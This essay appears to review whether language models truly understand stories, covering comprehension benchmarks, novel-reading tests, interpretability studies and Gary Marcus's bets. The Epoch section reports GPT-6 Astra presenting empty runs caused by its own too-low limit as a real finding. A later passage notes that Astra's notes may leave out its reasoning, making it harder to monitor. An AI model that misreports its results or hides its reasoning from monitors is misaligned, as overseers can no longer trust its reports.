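Models did much worse on a test that Marcus helped to write. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther, Marcus and two colleagues (2023, later revised) put 40 questions to seven models and 400 people. The texts are only one or two sentences long and need almost no background knowledge. A typical one reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Each model answered every question six times, three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to use one word.

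As a group, the seven models did no better than chance, while people were mostly right and rarely changed their answers. When Google's Gemini was told that John had read to himself, Anthony and Franck, it replied that it could not tell whether Franck had been read to, and its response requested further details, including what John was reading. Dentella and colleagues suggest that the models lack any operation for combining grammar and meaning, which is the book's argument about compositionality.

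The seven models' scores varied widely. ChatGPT-4 got 83 percent right, Llama 2 and Falcon got 66 percent each, and Google's Bard scored below chance. Marcus and Davis claim a limit on what deep learning can do at all, so the best model's score is better evidence about that claim than the average of all seven. Dentella and colleagues considered this objection and answered that 51 of the people made no mistakes, whereas ChatGPT-4 made some. That is a strict standard, because the other 349 people also made mistakes.

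Some of the questions are also doubtful. For half of them the correct answer is "no", although the text just doesn't mention the event. In one text Alice hugs Donna, and the question is whether Alice was hugged. The official answer is no, but hugs are usually mutual, so a careful reader might say that the text leaves it open.

Still, 83 percent is a poor score on sentences this simple. It is lower than GPT-4's score on the stories, probably because a story offers more clues. A reader can guess from the phrase "no good" alone that a man who calls his father-in-law that is probably not fond of him. Nothing about the names John, Mary and Lucy suggests who deceived whom, so a model has to work it out from the grammar. GPT-4 seems to have been better at common sense about ordinary events than at sentence structure, although Marcus and Davis had expected deep learning to struggle with both. Dentella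 and colleagues tested six of the models in December 2023 and Gemini in February 2024, and all seven are long out of date.

### Whole novels

A novel is a harder test of the cognitive model that Marcus and Davis described, because the reader must keep updating it for hundreds of pages. Famous novels are unsuitable unless researchers take precautions, because the web has many summaries of them.

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, dealt with the problem by using new books. Their benchmark, NoCha, covers 67 novels, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read each book wrote pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differed as little as possible. In one pair on NoCha's website, about Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that a character cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and the false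 claim is that she can. The "key" is really a cure for a poison.

A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so guessing would succeed on a quarter of the pairs. A model gets no credit if it calls both claims true, or if it gets only one right for a bad reason.

In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 55.8 percent of its pairs right. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4 percent, and every model with downloadable weights did worse than guessing. The models averaged 59.8 percent on pairs that a reader could check against a sentence or two, but 41.6 percent on pairs that required reasoning over the whole book. Their explanations were often wrong even when their verdicts were right. To check the claims, Karpinska and colleagues had other readers of the same books judge 152 of them, and these readers agreed with the official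 label on 148 (97.4 percent). That figure counts single claims, so the equivalent for pairs would be nearer 95 percent, still far above GPT-4o's score.

Later models have done much better on other tests. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels. Many of the books are old, and models might already know them, so they first asked four leading models every question without the book and discarded any that at least one model answered correctly. On the remaining questions, no model scored above 11.7 percent from memory. Given the whole book, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 72.1 percent. Gemini did as well on the longest novels as on the shortest.

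Gemini 2.5 Pro probably reads better than its score of 79.6 percent suggests. Du and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found errors in five, so even a perfect reader might lose a few points. Their filter also removed nearly everything well known about each book, presumably including many of the easier questions. They gave no score for human readers. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from mid-2025, and Google has since moved on to Gemini 4.

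*Narrative World Model*, a paper from July 2026, reports the best scores for newer models. Its test has 176 questions about long fiction. When given the chapter containing the answer, Claude Opus 4.8 got every question right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 175. Gemini's score is more convincing because Opus had helped vet the questions. The scores fell when software had to find the relevant material first. With the best system, which retrieves from a graph of the story, Opus scored 89.8 percent and Gemini 84.1 percent. Both scored 17.6 percent with ordinary passage retrieval.

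By 2026 a good model given the right chapter of a novel could answer almost any question of this kind about it, whereas the Allen Institute's program could not identify who had found the wallet. But finding the right chapter is part of what a reader does. According to Marcus and Davis, a person who has reached chapter 30 already has a record of what happened in chapter 4 and knows when it matters.

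Spotting a plot hole tests a reader's record of the story more directly than answering questions does, because the reader must notice a contradiction that no question points to. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues built such a test by planting continuity errors in short stories. According to *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini correctly judged whether a story contained a plot hole only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is a weakness in a model that could answer direct questions well, though o3-mini is now nearly two years old.

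### Combining many documents

Marcus and Davis also wanted machines that could combine information from many documents, as a scientist does when reviewing a field. Tests on single novels do not measure this. Some newer evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress and has tried delegating its own work to models.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round gave six models eleven tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff marked the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They add that this still counts as failure, because an editor would have sent back every one of these pieces.

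GPT-6 Astra made one error that looks like a failure of understanding. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A person who kept track of how the experiment worked would have suspected the limit first.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, fell short. These results support Marcus's view that impressive models remain unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about reading, because the tasks also require taste, planning and design. A model can produce a cluttered chart, for example, without having misunderstood a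 text.

### What "reliably" requires

Marcus and Davis have always asked for a machine that reads reliably, which is harder to achieve over many questions than over one. If a model answers each question about a novel correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance that it answers ten in a row correctly is *p*¹⁰.

| Correct on each question | All ten correct |
|---|---|
| 79.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro on SagaScale) | 10% |
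| 97% | 74% |
| 97.4% (human readers on NoCha) | 77% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 95% |

If a model is right 97 percent of the time, about a quarter of sets of ten answers will contain a mistake, and the user will not know which answer is wrong. Moving from 97 to 99 percent removes two thirds of the errors. If the errors are concentrated in a few difficult books, more sets of ten will be perfect than the table suggests.

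By the same arithmetic, NoCha's human readers would also make at least one mistake in nearly a quarter of their sets of ten, and the adults who heard the short stories did worse than that on implied questions. A fair standard for a model's reliability is therefore that of a competent person. The kind of error matters too. In all six of its failures on the short stories, GPT-4 answered that it could not tell, which does much less harm than a confident mistake because the user knows to check.

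### The bets

Marcus has turned the argument into forecasts. After Elon Musk predicted artificial general intelligence by 2029, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022). He predicted that AI would be unable to do five things in 2029. One was to "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations". He added that the key would be going beyond the literal text, and cited *Rebooting AI* for an explanation. The others were to follow a film, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed three of the five. Within a week other people had raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied.

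Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. A panel acceptable to both men will decide, and it may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, provided the cost would be modest.

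The novel-reading task is stricter than in 2022 because the novels must be new and the AI may not read reviews, which guards against contamination. It is also clearer about the questions, which should go beyond the text "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people", so the AI does not have to be a literary critic.

Brundage could easily lose even if AI passes this task. The list also includes writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries, and he can miss only two tasks and still win. In January 2025, forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning, while forecasters on the same site put the chance that AI would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030 at 99 percent.

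In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He did not go through them one by one. For the novel task, his verdict is hard to reconcile with models that answer 175 or 176 out of 176 questions when they have the right chapter, although that is not the same as reading a new novel from beginning to end in front of a judge.

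The bet does not set a pass mark, and the result may depend on one. Marcus and Brundage later proposed requiring success on 20 proofs out of 20 for the mathematical task. If the judges applied the same standard to 20 questions about a novel, a model that was right 99 percent of the time would pass about four times in five. NoCha's human readers, who were right 97.4 percent of the time, would pass about three times in five.

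## Whether language models build a model of the story

A correct answer about a story does not show how a language model arrived at it. The system may have matched patterns of words without any cognitive model of the story. It may have learned during training to form one inside its network, though nobody designed it to. Or it may write one down as it works, as a reader of a long Russian novel might keep a list of characters. These possibilities have different consequences for Marcus and Davis's claims.

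| How the model answers well | Reading requires a cognitive model | Deep learning alone cannot supply one | Machines need added symbolic methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches patterns, with no cognitive model | False, if the answers are reliable | Possibly true, but no longer important for reading | False |
| It forms a cognitive model inside the network | Survives | False | False, though such methods may help |
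| It writes an explicit model as it works | Survives | False, if training alone produced the habit | Right about explicit symbols, wrong about hand-coded knowledge |

Marcus thinks language models match patterns and are unreliable for that reason. If he is right, all his claims hold. Researchers have tested this by looking inside networks and by asking questions that a system with gaps in its model of the story would get wrong.

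### Looking for the story inside the network

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, reported an early positive result. They studied two language models, BART and T5, which were first trained on ordinary text and then on two kinds of very simple text. One described people draining, pouring and mixing beakers of coloured liquid. The other came from a text adventure game. If a player takes a key that was the only thing in a chest, the chest is now empty, although no sentence mentions this.

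A network turns each word it processes into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. Li and colleagues trained a classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement such as "the chest is empty" is true. They left the network unchanged and kept the probe too simple to work out the answer from the words alone. With T5, the probe got all the facts right for 96.9 percent of the objects in the game and 75.5 percent of the beakers. The best simple guesses made without the network scored 81.8 and 62.7 percent.

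A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the numbers inside the network. They took one text in which someone empties the first beaker and another in which someone empties the second, and replaced the first text's numbers for the second beaker with those from the other text. After the edit, T5's next instruction made sense for two empty beakers 75.4 percent of the time, even though neither text described two empty beakers. Without the edit, it did so 37.9 percent of the time after one text and 29.1 percent after the other.

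So T5 did keep track of the beakers, and what it wrote next depended on that record. But the record was poor. The probe recovered the complete state of the game only 53.8 percent of the time and the complete state of the beakers only 14.3 percent of the time, though Li and colleagues said most people would find these tasks very simple.

### What each character believes

A cognitive model of a story has to record what the characters believe, such as Thompson's mistaken belief about his wallet, as well as what is true. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, investigated the way much larger models do this, chiefly Meta's Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, and each fills a different opaque container with a different drink. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob did not see Carla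 fill her container, the right answer for what he believes it holds is "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues found that the network labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Alongside each drink, it stores the labels of the character and container that belong with it. When a question names Carla and her container, the network uses their labels to find the label of the matching drink, then uses that label to retrieve the word. The researchers call each retrieval a lookback.

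The researchers tested this by copying the network's activity from one story into another. In the first story, Bob pours beer, Carla pours coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". In the second story, the drinks are different, and the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. They took the network's activity when it was about to answer "tea" and copied it into the first story. If that activity contained the word itself, the answer should change to "tea". If it contained only a label meaning "the first drink", the network should look up the first drink in the first story and answer "beer", which was not the right answer in either story.

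Copying the activity from the middle of the network, layers 34 to 52, consistently changed the answer to "beer". When the activity was copied from beyond layer 56, the answer was "tea" in all 80 cases. Word association cannot easily explain the answer "beer", since nothing in the tea story suggests it. The mechanism works much like a pointer in an ordinary computer program, one of the elementary symbolic operations that Marcus and Davis thought deep learning lacked.

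The network also used a separate label for who could see whom. When the researchers copied activity from a story where one character could watch the other into a story where he could not, the network's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

Prakash and colleagues used only stories about which the model had answered correctly, so the study shows how the network succeeds but doesn't measure how often. The stories also follow a template and have two characters. The researchers found the same mechanism in two other models and in another set of stories, but a novel has far more characters, whose beliefs change over hundreds of pages.

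### Chess and taxis

The following month Marcus took the opposite view in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025). He returned to the wallet story and complained that nobody can locate where a language model stores everything it knows about Mr. Thompson. He knew of only one solid demonstration that such a network reliably maintained and used a full model of even modest complexity, and it involved the board game Othello.

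Marcus's main evidence was chess. ChatGPT could correctly explain that a queen cannot jump over a knight, and then make that move in a game. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, got OpenAI's o3 to attempt illegal moves after as few as four moves. Marcus argued that a model can imitate the opening from the many games in its training data, but needs a record of the board in the middle of a game, where most positions are new. He concluded that language models "never induce proper world models of anything", a much stronger claim than his examples support.

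Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) had measured a similar weakness more precisely in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a sequence of turns, without giving them a map. One network was trained on shortest routes and another on random ones. Both nearly always predicted a legal turn, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new journeys. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest.

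| Share of turns replaced | Valid routes, network trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, network trained on random wanderings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

The network trained on shortest routes went wrong on a third of its journeys when only one turn in a hundred changed, whereas a driver with a map would find another street. The other network handled these changes much better, but when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, the map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

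They used a version of Connect 4 to show how a system with such gaps can pass ordinary tests. In this version, players keep dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes an illegal move only when that column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, its choice is legal in more than 99 percent of positions. The program would therefore get a nearly perfect score on a test that checks only whether the next move is legal.

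Questions about a story can have the same weakness. A language model that wrongly recorded the wallet in Thompson's pocket throughout could still correctly answer questions about who owned it and how much money it held. It would fail only on questions that depend on where the wallet was. A language model can also guess answers about familiar plots and puzzles from how they usually go, but this stops working when someone alters them. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that models make errors on altered puzzles because they lack any real representation of what a man, a woman or a boat is.

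Vafa and colleagues found something similar in language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 out of 1 on the measure of this kind of consistency.

### An accurate map, badly used

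But mistakes like these do not prove that a network has no model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random wanderings and found an accurate map. For 99.6 percent of the intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the network's activity at least nine times out of ten. They edited that activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection, one turn from its destination. The network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 percent of 200 trials, and never did so without the edit.

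The network did not reliably keep track of where it was on the map. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a ride, when the destination was still far away, the pattern for the true position weakened, and the pattern for another intersection could replace it. The network then proposed a turn that would have been legal at that other intersection. Its training data had very few rides that were still far from the destination so late. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every turn, success on rides with detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of those rides still failed.

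The conclusion of Vafa and colleagues is better supported for their other networks. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 17.1 percent of intersections to the same standard in one of the same size that was trained on slightly varied shortest routes. So whether a network forms a good map depends heavily on its training data, and may also depend on how long it is trained. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that the original networks went through their data only once, which is generally too little for performance to level off.

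These results weaken Marcus's inference from chess, since a system that makes illegal moves may still have a record of the board. Beckmann and colleagues also cite studies that found internal representations in networks trained on games and puzzles besides Othello, of the game in chess networks and of the maze in maze networks. But the taxi networks and most of these others each learned a single small world with fixed rules, which is much easier than learning to read. Marcus's practical complaint also still holds, because a driver who has an accurate map but misjudges where he is will still get his passenger there late. According to a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, which Beckmann and colleagues cite, language models have this problem too, since they can form a representation from the text in front of them and then fail to use it.

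### What counts as a world model

Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities. He usually adds that they should be explicit, like a database in which a programmer can find Thompson's entry. Prakash and colleagues found where a network stored which drink belonged to Carla, though they needed dozens of experiments. If "explicit" means that a programmer put the entry there, no trained network can qualify, however well it reads. Human readers would not qualify either, since nobody can find Thompson's entry in a reader's brain.

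The demand for stability is fairer, and researchers can test whether a system meets it. Marcus's example was the actor Harry Shearer, whom ChatGPT described as British although Wikipedia and many other pages list his birthplace as Los Angeles. A system with one stable record of Shearer would give the same nationality for him in every conversation.

In 2022, Alexander responded to Marcus's claim of "zero qualitative change" by questioning whether people have world models in Marcus's sense. He thought people have messy patterns of thought that approximate a model when they work well. As an example, he described a dream in which his bride did not come to the wedding, so he married a friend to avoid disappointing the guests, which made sense to him in the dream. He also cited the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria, who told an Uzbek peasant that there were no camels in Germany and then asked whether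 a certain German city had any. The man answered that if it was a large city, it should have camels.

Alexander suggested that the brain begins by predicting simple patterns and adds deeper layers, and that modelling the world is one of the deepest. Other parts of the brain can often take over from a damaged one, which he took as a sign that modelling the world does not depend on a specially built region. A large enough neural network might then learn to do it in the same way.

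His examples show that human world models work unevenly, but not that prediction alone produced them. He also accepted that evolution has built some things into the brain. The lookbacks are better evidence for his view, because a network that began by predicting text ended up with a mechanism that tracks two people's beliefs separately. Marcus can still answer that this mechanism has to work reliably outside a two-sentence story. He had also written that language models were inherently weak at understanding the physical and psychological world unless someone combined them with symbolic systems, and that he could retire if this ever changed.

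Alexander also referred his readers to *Human Psycholinguists: A Critical Appraisal*, an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist that uses Marcus's earlier work to argue against him. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus had argued that the simple networks of the time could not represent structure or extend a rule to new cases. nostalgebraist agreed. If one input to such a network is always zero during training, the connections from that input never change, so the network learns nothing about it. The network that could copy only even numbers had a similar defect. Later designs apply what they learn at one position in a text to other positions, which removes this obstacle.

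Marcus and many linguists hold that grammar requires structured representations. GPT-2 wrote grammatical English, so nostalgebraist concluded that it must have such representations, even if nobody could see them in its design. This argument is strong for grammar but does not extend to keeping track of a story, which GPT-2 did badly while writing fluently. nostalgebraist later conceded having exaggerated in the essay how closely the new networks resembled what Marcus wanted in 2001, because Marcus had wanted designers to build in much more human knowledge.

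### GPT-6 Astra and the remedy

Both sides could cite results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, reported that Astra scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, and 99 percent when different software connected it to the test. Astra took compact symbolic notes as it worked. In one environment it recorded the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and worked out what each control did. ARC Prize called this the most precise symbolic model of a new environment that it had seen.

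In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic world models, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. He described his post as very tentative. He considered the key question to be how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Marcus has a good case that he was right about the value of explicit models. Astra's notes are records that a person can inspect and the system can update, much as he had recommended. But Marcus and Davis also said that deep learning alone could not supply such models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the system to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and alignment, none of which involves writing common sense into a machine by hand. If that account is complete, a trained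 network learned to write symbolic models without the hand-built knowledge that the book called for, and the book's claim about deep learning is wrong, at least for small artificial worlds.

It is harder to say whether the account is complete. Marcus complained that little is known about how Astra works, and OpenAI may have added components it has not described. He also noted that Astra appears harder to monitor than earlier systems, so its notes may leave out much of its reasoning.

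The argument depends partly on what counts as neurosymbolic. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes hybrids in which neural networks recognise patterns and classical AI techniques help with planning and reasoning. If Astra's network both writes the notes and reasons from them, it does not fit that description. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call the field a "broad church". It may be broad enough to include Astra, but if so, the remedy no longer rules out what the critics predicted. Alexander's forecast about neurosymbolic parts concerned only deliberate additions, so a network that learned by itself to take symbolic notes would also fit it.

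Separate evidence shows that deliberate hybrids are useful. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving program with no neural network. It scored 13.33 percent on a public set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series, for a small fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the previous year's best purely neural entry, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest's puzzles, which they report is better than either could do alone. This supports the remedy as a way to save money and improve a weaker network, but does not show that a strong network needs the help.

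Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a test of robustness in his newsletter in late 2026. An AI agent receives a sample of unknown material and a simulator of how heat passes through it, and must infer the material's properties from a few experiments. The researchers do not tell the agent that the simulator may be wrong, for example because the real sample contains a glued joint. To succeed, the agent must notice that the model of the world it was given is inaccurate. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Marcus had asked about this kind of robustness, but the test has a checkable answer, and he had expected Astra to do best on such problems.
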